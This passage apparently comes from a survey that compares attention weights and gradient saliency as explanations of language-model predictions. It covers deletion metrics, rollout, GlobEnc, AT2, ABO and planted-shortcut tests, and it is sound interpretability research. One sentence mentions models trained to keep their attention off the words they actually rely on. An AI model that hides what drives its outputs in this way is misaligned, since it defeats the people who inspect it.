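Several studies of current language models use soft deletion, which removes tokens at random according to their scores. With scores between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness does the reverse, so it usually removes high-scoring tokens. Both measure how far the model's next-token distribution shifts, relative to the shift when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both, unlike in the original definitions.

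*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used the sum of the two scores to compare ten methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were completing a factual statement, predicting a word that depends on a distant earlier word (LongRA), and continuing a biography (WikiBio). The table shows the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to the score for random attributions, averaged over the models. A negative number means the method did worse than random.

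| Method | Facts | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Attention, multiplied across layers | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Gradient×input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Both forms of attention did much worse than the gradient methods on all three tasks. Noiser, the method the paper introduces, did best. It adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and finds the largest amount that leaves the predicted word unchanged. It then takes the smallest such amount over all tokens, applies it to each token in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted word falls. The LongRA averages may be unreliable, because the results for two Gemma models of different sizes are identical to four decimal places for eight of the ten methods,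 which looks like a copying error.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more general flaw in these soft metrics. The expected number of tokens the test keeps is the sum of the scores. If one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives each word half that score, the two methods agree on the words' relative importance. But soft sufficiency keeps 1.5 words on average for the first method and 0.75 for the second, so the first will usually look more faithful.

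The effect was large when they tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on film reviews from IMDb:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Gradient×input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM (a method of their own that combines gradients with attention) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat attention and both gradient methods because they kept over four times as many words. If Noiser also tends to give high scores, the same flaw could explain part of its lead. It is less likely to explain the gap between attention and gradient×input, since those two methods kept about the same number of words here.

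Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

All methods then keep the same expected share of tokens. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

The correction equalises the amount of text but not the spread of the scores. With a target of 0.5, the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 stay the same. To reach the same target, the halved scores require an α of about 0.45 and become 0.70, 0.54 and 0.26. Both sets rank the words identically, but the test keeps the most important word 90% of the time for one method and 70% for the other. The corrected metrics still depend on the size of the scores, which matters for methods like the gradient norm, whose scores have no natural scale.

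### Attention and gradients on current models

Huang and Chan used the corrected metrics to compare last-layer attention with gradient methods on three sentiment or question-answering datasets and two text-generation datasets. The table shows averages over all five, and higher is better throughout.

| Model and measure | Attention | Plain gradient | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients | Random |
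|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sufficiency | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, sufficiency | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sufficiency | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, comprehensiveness | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

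No method led on sufficiency across the models, and attention and gradients differed little. On comprehensiveness, the apparent advantage of gradients on the smaller Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 and the three gradient methods between 0.54 and 0.55. On BoolQ, every method scored between 1.6 and 2.4, far higher than on the other datasets. A score above 1 means that removing some tokens moved the output further than zeroing the whole input, which suggests that the model was reacting to a strange input.

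An ordinary deletion test produced the same split between datasets, with the better method depending on the task even for a single model. Huang and Chan removed tokens in steps of 5% and measured how readily the predicted label changed. For the smaller Llama on IMDb reviews, attention scored 0.257, gradient×input 0.193 and the plain gradient 0.168, which was below random at 0.177. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.239, barely above random, while both gradient methods scored 0.296. Attention also scored higher than these gradient methods on a second sentiment dataset, and the pattern was the same for Mistral.

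Attention did much better in these results than in *Noiser*, although both studies used attention from the last layer. The studies used different models and mostly different tasks, so the change of metric can't fully explain the difference. But on WikiBio, the one dataset they share, attention was close to gradient×input under the corrected metrics and far behind it in *Noiser*.

### Different ways to remove a token

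Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test whether the judgment of which method is faithful depends on how tokens are removed. They keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much of the prediction remains, then do the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats, so chance would give 50%. One version of the test deletes the remaining tokens, and another replaces them with stretches of text from other examples.

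They applied this to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention averaged over all layers and heads. With deletion, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and English dataset. But the most striking case, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, depended on the replacement:

| | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Other tokens deleted | 86.4% | 83.7% |
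| Other tokens replaced | 42.6% | 83.4% |

Attention looks slightly better than gradients here when tokens are deleted, but when they are replaced, it does worse than chance and far worse than gradients. Replacement is also imperfect, because the borrowed text can contain words that sway the prediction. For attention on short texts, the median gap between deletion and replacement results was only 1.7 percentage points, so large reversals were uncommon. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates than deletion.

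Other details of the test can also reverse the ranking of the methods. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on German text and kept a tenth of the tokens, gradients beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2%, but when they kept half, attention won by 66.6% to 42.0%. On e-SNLI, rewording the prompt raised the win rate of gradients for GPT-2 from 14.7% to 68.6%, while attention's barely changed.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English results were below 50%, and 14 of those 18 were for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, which is too strong for the half that were within five points of chance. But some individual failures were clear. For a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient ranked "a" highest, and every random set did better.

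They also compared win rates with human rationales, the words people had marked as evidence for the correct label. On e-SNLI, the correlation between a text's win rate and its overlap with the human rationale was between -0.04 and 0.04 for all three models they tested. This supports separating plausibility from faithfulness, since highlights that match human judgment were no more likely to pass the test. It doesn't prove that the two are unrelated in general, because all the texts came from one dataset and random variation in the win rates of single texts would weaken any correlation.

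### What the test can decide between attention and saliency

A deletion test can show which method is better for choosing words to remove. If a developer wants to shorten prompts, and deleting the words picked by attention changes the model's output less often than deleting those picked by gradients, attention is the better choice for that model and that kind of prompt. The test should delete words the same way the finished program will. A result for one model may not carry over to another, especially for single words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of deletions across models and found typical agreement of 0.451 for whole sentences but only 0.168 for single words.

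Deleting tokens can't show whether attention weights or saliency methods are generally more faithful, because their ranking changes with the task, what replaces the deleted tokens, and the share of tokens removed. A low score also doesn't prove that a measure of sensitivity is wrong.

Many deletion tests also fail to expose one of attention's main weaknesses, which is that attention weights don't distinguish words that support a prediction from words that count against it. Soft metrics measure how far the output moves but not in which direction, so they credit both kinds of words equally. *Surrogate Fidelity* also recorded the direction and found attention uninformative about the signed effect of deleting part of the input.

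The results also depend on whether the attention weights are held fixed. As in the "Dull film" example, removing a token normally changes the other attention weights, so the test measures the effect of that change together with the loss of the token's information. Huang and Chan repeated their test with the original attention weights frozen. Gradient×input then had slightly better average sufficiency than attention on both smaller models (0.58 versus 0.57 on Llama and 0.55 versus 0.54 on Mistral). Freezing the weights isolates the information a token carries, but the weights have to be free to change if the test is to show what would happen if the token were really missing.

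A result is more convincing when it holds for several kinds of removal. Attention's win rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI was 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with replacement, so it's unlikely to be high just because shortened texts are strange. But both tests only compare the chosen tokens with random ones, so they don't show whether the method found the most important tokens. Researchers can check that only when they know those tokens in advance, for example because they planted them.

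## Can attention be corrected or trained to find the tokens that matter?

Most of the deletion tests above used raw attention weights, either from the last layer or averaged over all layers and heads. These weights leave out how earlier layers mix tokens, what the value vectors contain, and what later layers do with the result. Some researchers have tried to add these missing parts one at a time. Others use deletions to learn which heads to trust, or change the model so that its weights are easier to interpret.

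### Following attention through the layers

The simplest repair uses nothing but attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. The first, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix of weights, W. It then averages W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers:

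A = 0.5W + 0.5I

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Suppose a two-layer model reads "dull film" from left to right and predicts from the vector at "film". The position of "dull" can attend only to itself. The position of "film" gives "dull" a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.4 in the second. Averaging with the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.2, and leaves "film" with 0.6 and 0.8. The totals are then

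"dull": 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

"film": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The second layer's weights rank "film" above "dull", 0.6 to 0.4, but rollout ranks "dull" first because the vector at "film" already contains much of "dull".

The second method, attention flow, treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that can pass from the output to each token. In the example, "dull" can receive 0.2 through its own position and 0.4 through the position of "film", for a total of 0.6. "Film" can also receive 0.6, the capacity of its pipe in the first layer, so flow gives both words the same score. Abnar and Zuidema likewise found that flow tends to identify a set of important tokens without distinguishing sharply among them.

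One test of attention rollout and attention flow used a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single token, reached 0.69, so much of the improvement could have come from reading a different layer. The methods helped very little on a version of BERT that classified film reviews, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

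Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that process text from left to right. In the two-word example, each layer can move some of the share from "film" to "dull", but not back. Even if "film" kept 80% in every layer, rollout would give it less than 0.1% after 32 layers. They recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

Rollout also gives the same scores whichever output the user wants to explain, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. *AtMan* (2023) tried to adapt rollout to a generative model by adding the answer to the prompt and reading the attention from the answer's positions. AtMan's own method changes the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, it had a mean average precision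 of 73.7, compared with 23.1 for rollout. Flow was too slow to test on large models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as describing only how attention passes information along, not how the model's vectors change.

### Adding the vectors that attention moves

Rollout always gives equal weight to a position's old vector and the heads' output. But their relative sizes can change which word ranks first, as the earlier two-layer example showed, and the attention weights don't include those sizes.

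*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) measures how much each position contributes to every position's vector in a layer. For each pair of positions, it multiplies each head's attention weight by the transformed value vector and adds the results over the heads. When the two positions are the same, it also adds the vector that entered the layer. It then applies the scaling from the layer's two normalisation steps and takes the length of the result. These lengths replace the attention weights in rollout. The method leaves out the direct effect of the feedforward layers, because a nonlinear function can't be split exactly into one part per token.

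They tested each addition on BERT by comparing the scores with a form of gradient×input that takes the length of the product. The table shows average rank correlations:

| What rollout combines | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights and an equal residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights and the measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
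| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths with the residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row is ordinary rollout, which did not correlate positively with the saliency scores on two of the three tasks. Most of the improvement comes from including vector lengths and the residual connection. Adding only the first normalisation step removed that improvement, and adding the second restored it. The two steps apparently offset each other, so a more complete description of the model can give worse scores until it includes both.

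These correlations show that GlobEnc agrees with a saliency method, which raises Bastings and Filippova's question of why the user shouldn't compute the saliency scores directly. Modarressi and colleagues point to the time gradients take to compute. They report that one gradient-based method took about two hours on 256 texts, while all of their attention-based scores took five seconds. But that method computes gradients between every pair of vectors in adjacent layers, whereas ordinary gradient×input needs only one backward pass per text.

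Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, take a similar approach, called ALTI. It measures how much each token contributes to each position after attention, the residual connection and normalisation, then combines these contributions across layers. They report that ALTI is more faithful than gradient-based methods.

Lengths still can't show whether a token supports the output. Suppose the final vector (2, 1) is the sum of (3, −1) from "dull" and (−1, 2) from "film", and the logit for "negative" is its first entry. "Dull" adds 3 to the logit and "film" subtracts 1. But their vectors' lengths are 3.2 and 2.2, so "film" looks like a substantial part of the evidence when it counts against the prediction.

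In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) avoid this by carrying a separate vector for each input token through every layer, then converting each vector into its token's share of the prediction. Unlike GlobEnc, the method includes the feedforward layers. They report that it consistently beat gradient-based and earlier vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests. Attention weights are only one part of the calculation, and the method has more in common with layer-wise relevance propagation than with reading an attention heatmap.

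### Adding gradients

A gradient can measure how later layers use each head's result. In the one-layer model from earlier, multiplying an attention weight by its gradient gives the token's contribution. In a deeper model, the gradient also accounts for everything between that head and the output, so a head whose result later layers don't use gets a score near zero.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines such gradients with relevance scores from LRP. The method multiplies the two for each attention weight, drops negative products, averages over heads and multiplies the results across layers, much as rollout does. The scores therefore depend on the output being explained. A follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), covers models that combine two kinds of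 input, such as text and images, and models with separate encoders and decoders.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, use a similar product for text generation. In one layer, the score of token i is

score(i) = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic),

where v_ic is entry c of the token's value vector, w_c is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to entry c of the attention layer's output, and λᵢ is a modified attention weight. By default, they add the scores over 32 layers. Without the modification, the sum would be the token's contribution to a linear approximation of the logit.

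Huang and Chan rescale the attention scores to run from 0 to 1, instead of applying softmax, to reveal tokens that resemble the most attended one but receive little attention. If three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and −2, softmax gives them weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and rescaling gives 1, 0.75 and 0. But the model never used the rescaled weights, so a high rescaled weight may reflect a similarity that didn't influence the output.

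The Grad-ELLM results don't settle whether this helps. On Llama, Grad-ELLM had an average soft sufficiency of 0.401 on the paper's corrected version of the metric, compared with 0.278 for attention, 0.329 for gradient×input and 0.379 for random scores. On Mistral, random scores had the best soft comprehensiveness, at 0.548 compared with 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Because random scores do so well on these tests, Grad-ELLM's small lead over them on Llama is weak evidence for the method.

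### A cheaper rule for combining layers

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, use only the attention weights from the position that predicts the next token, without tracing attention through other positions. In each layer, their method, MACS, takes the highest weight that any head gives to an input token, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2. It then multiplies the results across layers. With two layers, a token with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while a token with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.92 × 0.28 = 0.26, so steady attention counts for more than a single peak. The added 0.2 prevents one layer from reducing a token's score to almost nothing.

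On 350 questions about short passages, Lan and colleagues measured how highly each method ranked the words of the correct answer in the passage, using Llama 3.1 8B. They also masked tokens in order of their scores and measured how far the model's response changed:

| Method | Finding the answer | Masking test | Extra memory | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 11% | 23% |
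| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 33% | 53% |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 1% | 78% |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 62% | 59% |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |

The first column uses whichever generation step gave the best result for each text. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't choose that step, so the column overstates how well the methods would work in practice. MACS and AttnLRP were about equal on the masking test, which doesn't have this problem.

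Taking the highest weight across heads explains little of MACS's improvement over rollout, since MACS still scored 0.570 when it averaged over heads instead. Reading the weights directly at the predicting position may matter more than tracing them through every other position. The task also suits attention, because the model can answer by copying a few words from the passage.

### Learning which heads to trust

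Taking the maximum or the average treats all heads alike, although some heads look up relevant text and others do something else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn from deletions how much weight each head deserves. Their method, AT2, scores token i as

score(i) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(i),

where aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives to token i, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. The sum covers every head in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 1,024 coefficients.

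AT2 learns them as follows:

1. The model responds to each of 2,000 training prompts, and the program records the attention weights.
2. For each response, the program masks a random half of the input tokens, on average, and recomputes the probability of the response. It does this 32 times.
3. The program adds up the scores of the tokens left in each time, and adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the response.

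Suppose one attention head gives "dull" a weight of 0.7 and "film" 0.1, and a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the heads ranks "film" first, by 0.45 to 0.40. But if deleting "dull" lowers the log-odds by 1.4 and deleting "film" lowers them by 0.2, coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0 for the second reproduce both effects exactly. If the first head then gives "boring" 0.6 and "plot" 0.05 in a new review, the same coefficients produce scores of 1.2 and 0.1, with no deletions needed.

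AT2's coefficients can be negative, so it can give a token a negative score. Negative scores can identify evidence against the response only if some heads regularly attend to such evidence, because each head has the same coefficient for every text.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models, using four document datasets and two datasets in which the model reasons before answering. They scored it by the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient norm. It did about as well as methods that fit a new linear model to many random deletions of each text, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself.

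Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images, deleting regions of the picture instead of words. These are their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B over five kinds of task:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |
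| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because they are all positive, so their sum still falls as more of the picture disappears. Averaged attention does only slightly better. Learning the coefficients matched AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the running time.

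These tests favour AT2 over the gradient norm and AttnLRP because, of the three, only AT2 learns from the same kind of deletion that the tests use. Replacing the deleted words with other text changed some rankings in Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, and it could also change AT2's coefficients.

Pruning gives more independent evidence. In HotpotQA, each question requires facts from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the model answer once, used AT2 to keep only the highest-scoring passages, and asked the question again. The answers improved more than when the passages were chosen by averaged attention or by 32 new deletions per text, though keeping only the two correct passages worked better still.

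Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes. A method that deletes tokens and reruns the model 32 times per text uses that much after 2,000 texts, so AT2 saves computation only for users with more texts than that. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it has to recompute attention weights that the model's software didn't save.

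Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding up separate scores can't capture interactions between tokens, and that attention weights aren't specific to the word the model predicted.

### Pushing the attention

AT2 leaves the model's attention as it is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, change it. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), adds a number bⱼ to every attention score that token j receives, using the same number in all heads and layers. It then adjusts these biases to minimise

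loss = −log p(target) + λ Σⱼ σ(bⱼ),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first part rewards biases that make the target output more likely. The second penalises large biases, so that only a few tokens should end up with high ones. The final biases are the scores.

The biases show which tokens would raise the probability of the target if the model attended to them more, and these may not be the tokens it relied on. Suppose a one-layer classifier reading "dull, awful film" gives "dull" a weight of 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each. If the words' effects uᵢ are 2, 5 and 0, the output y is 2.01, of which "dull" supplies 1.96. By the formula given earlier, a small bias on a word changes the output at the rate αᵢ(uᵢ − y), which is −0.01 for "dull", +0.03 for "awful" and −0.02 for "film". To raise the output, ABO would therefore reduce the bias on "dull" and increase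 it on "awful", which supplied only 0.05 of the output.

One of Zhang and colleagues' own experiments shows the same difference. They took 50 maths problems that a model had answered wrongly after overlooking an important word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining students". They picked out the overlooked words by hand and added a positive bias to them, and the model then solved 45 of the problems. This is a way to correct the mistakes, but a high score for "remaining" would not describe how the model reached its original answer, because the word had too little influence on that answer.

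With this penalty, the loss as written also has no minimum. Softmax depends only on differences between attention scores, so lowering every bias by the same amount reduces the penalty without changing the prediction. Unless the program adds a further constraint, the scores depend on where the optimisation starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues report that results vary between runs and texts, which they attribute to the irregular shape of the function being optimised.

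ABO is a natural choice when the goal is to change the output. When it chose one word per prompt to replace with "negative", 89.7% of the continuations were negative, compared with 69.3% when AT2 chose the word and 53.6% for the original prompts. It also did well at shortening long prompts. This table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on questions about long documents after the program removed the lowest-scoring tokens:

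| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

Both attention-based methods beat the gradient norm, and the gap widened as fewer tokens remained. Tokens that could support the target are worth keeping in a shortened prompt, whether or not the model relied on them in the full prompt. But ABO lacks AT2's main advantage, because it has to run a new optimisation for every text. Zhang and colleagues also tested both methods on prompts with a hidden message, which the next section covers.

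### Training models for clearer weights

Another option is to change the model so that its raw attention weights are more informative. If a recurrent classifier's hidden states are all nearly the same, their weighted sum is nearly the same whatever the attention weights are. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) therefore trained classifiers to keep the hidden states different from one another, in one version by adding a penalty for similarity to the training loss. Predictions then depended more on the attention weights, and the weights agreed better with gradient-based scores, with little loss of accuracy.

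This training makes it matter which hidden state gets the attention. It doesn't ensure that the hidden state at "film" is about "film", because hidden states can differ from one another and still each contain information from many words.

Sparse attention, which replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, addresses neither problem. For attention scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while sparsemax, a common alternative, gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The shorter list of attended positions looks easier to interpret.

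Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three text classification datasets with recurrent and transformer models. On film reviews, making attention sparser weakened its correlation with the importance of the input tokens. Attention agreed much better with the importance of the hidden states, so sparse weights can pick out a few important positions without showing which few input words matter.

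Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the input tokens influenced each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (one token had all the influence) to 1 (all tokens had equal influence). For the recurrent model on film reviews, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. For the transformer, it fell from 0.76 to 0.72. They suggest that a model forced to attend to fewer positions may combine information from more words at each one. The low correlation alone wouldn't prove this, because the importance scores aren't ground truth. But its decline gives no reason to expect sparse weights to be better explanations. They note that another study from 2020 found sparsity helpful on a different measure.

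### Do the repairs answer the case against attention?

Most of these corrections support Bastings and Filippova's argument, which was about raw attention weights. GlobEnc and DecompX combine the weights with the vectors that attention moves, and Chefer and colleagues add gradients. When such a method succeeds, it shows that the weights alone lacked important information.

AT2 shows most clearly that finding out which heads carry useful information requires an outside measure of effect. It starts with equal coefficients for all heads, which is the same as averaging attention, and all its later gains come from the measured effects of deletions. The attention weights must already contain enough information to predict those effects, or no choice of coefficients would help.

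MACS is a partial exception because it matched AttnLRP in the masking test without using gradients, value vectors or deletions. If that result also holds for answers that aren't copied from a passage, a good fixed rule for reading attention weights may sometimes be enough to find the tokens that matter.

The results also weaken Bastings and Filippova's claim that there is no argument for using attention to show a developer which tokens mattered. A company scoring every response of a busy service could save a lot of computation with AT2, and would get better scores on the deletion tests than with the gradient norm.

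Fitting the coefficients also lets a user check how well attention weights predict the effects of deletions, which can't be done by looking at the raw weights alone. If a model had been trained with Pruthi and colleagues' penalty to keep its attention off the words it relied on, its attention weights might predict those effects poorly. A user could discover this by testing the fitted coefficients on new texts.

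## How do the methods perform when the important tokens are known in advance?

Researchers can insert a made-up word into thousands of training texts and make that word decide the label. A classifier trained on these texts will learn to rely on the word, so a saliency method should rank it first. For language models, researchers instead hide a short message in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. The important tokens are known in both kinds of test, unlike in deletion tests, but so far different methods have done best in each.

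### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and Filippova's argument was that researchers should first name a goal and a user. They followed this advice a year later with a test for developers who want to find shortcuts in a text classifier. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe it in six steps:

1. Choose the type of shortcut that the saliency methods should reveal.
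2. Copy some of the original texts, insert the shortcut and set each label to match it. Add these texts to the training data, and build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of the new test texts with each saliency method.
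6. Count how often the shortcut tokens come out on top.

They used three types of shortcut, built from made-up tokens such as #0 and #1:

- With a single token, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- With a token in context, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third made-up token is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

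The last two types resemble a shortcut found in real data. Earlier studies found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". No single token in that phrase is enough to identify the rating, and the order of the tokens matters.

The models passed the check in step 4. Those trained on mixed data labeled at least 99.7% of the new test texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, so the other words didn't reveal the label. For the token-in-context shortcut, high accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses both tokens. The third made-up token is in every test text, so a model could label each text from #0 or #1 alone. Bastings and colleagues made this less likely by also inserting one of the shortcut's two tokens by itself into some ordinary training texts without changing their labels.

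### Which methods found the planted tokens?

Such a test is useful because the methods can disagree about the same word. When a BERT classifier was applied to one film review, the gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, gradient×input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in the reviews couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

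The planted shortcuts made it possible to compare the methods on BERT and on a BiLSTM, the recurrent network used in many of the 2019 experiments. The comparison measures precision, which for a shortcut of k tokens is the share of those tokens that appear among a method's top k. A precision of 0.5 on a two-token shortcut usually means that the method found one of the two tokens. The table gives the range of precision over three datasets: short excerpts from film reviews, full film reviews from IMDb, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

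| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | BiLSTM, one token | BiLSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Average of the gradient's entries | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.59 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (mask or unknown-word baseline) | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
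| LIME (3,000 samples) | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66 to 0.85 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the BiLSTM it typically found only one token of a pair, and the other could be far down the list. In toxic-comment texts with a token in context, a reader would have to read the top 26 tokens on average to find both, compared with the top two on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

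Gradient×input found every single-token shortcut in the BiLSTM but did poorly on BERT. Even on the BiLSTM, its precision fell to 0.35 on token-in-context shortcuts in full film reviews, so testing only single-token shortcuts would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

### Small choices with large effects

Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking the gradient's length made the best method for BERT useless. Before its first layer, BERT normalises the vector at each position by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every entry of an embedding therefore doesn't change the output, so the gradient's entries must sum to zero, and any nonzero average that a program reports is rounding error. For example, a gradient of (3, −4, 1) has a length of 5.1 but an average of 0.

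The division step may be what hurts gradient×input. Because of it, making the whole vector 10% longer also has no effect. If a program uses the vector just before normalisation, with the position information already added, the dot product of gradient and vector is zero for every token, apart from rounding and a tiny constant in the divisor. This would fit the finding that integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient×input in all nine BERT tests, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. If a vector's length makes no difference, the model receives the same normalised input at every point on the path after the baseline.

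A poor configuration can make a whole family of methods look bad. Bastings and colleagues point to a study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the entries and found single-token shortcuts in film-review excerpts only 12% to 13% of the time. Other settings mattered too:

- For integrated gradients on BERT, precision on single tokens in full film reviews was 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline and 0.28 with padding tokens.
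- Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision of integrated gradients on single tokens in toxic comments from 0.69 to about 0.27, again with mask tokens. It made little difference to the other gradient methods.
- Using 1,000 samples instead of 100 raised LIME's precision on ordered pairs in full film reviews from 0.44 to 0.70 on BERT. Using 3,000 raised it only to 0.71.

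These figures come from one training run per model. The planted tokens are also easier targets than real shortcuts in at least one respect. Because #0 and #1 were new to the vocabulary, the model learned their embeddings only from texts with planted tokens. Words like "eastwood" also occur in texts where they are unrelated to the label, so a method that finds #0 may still miss a name that the model uses as a shortcut.

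### Can attention find a planted word?

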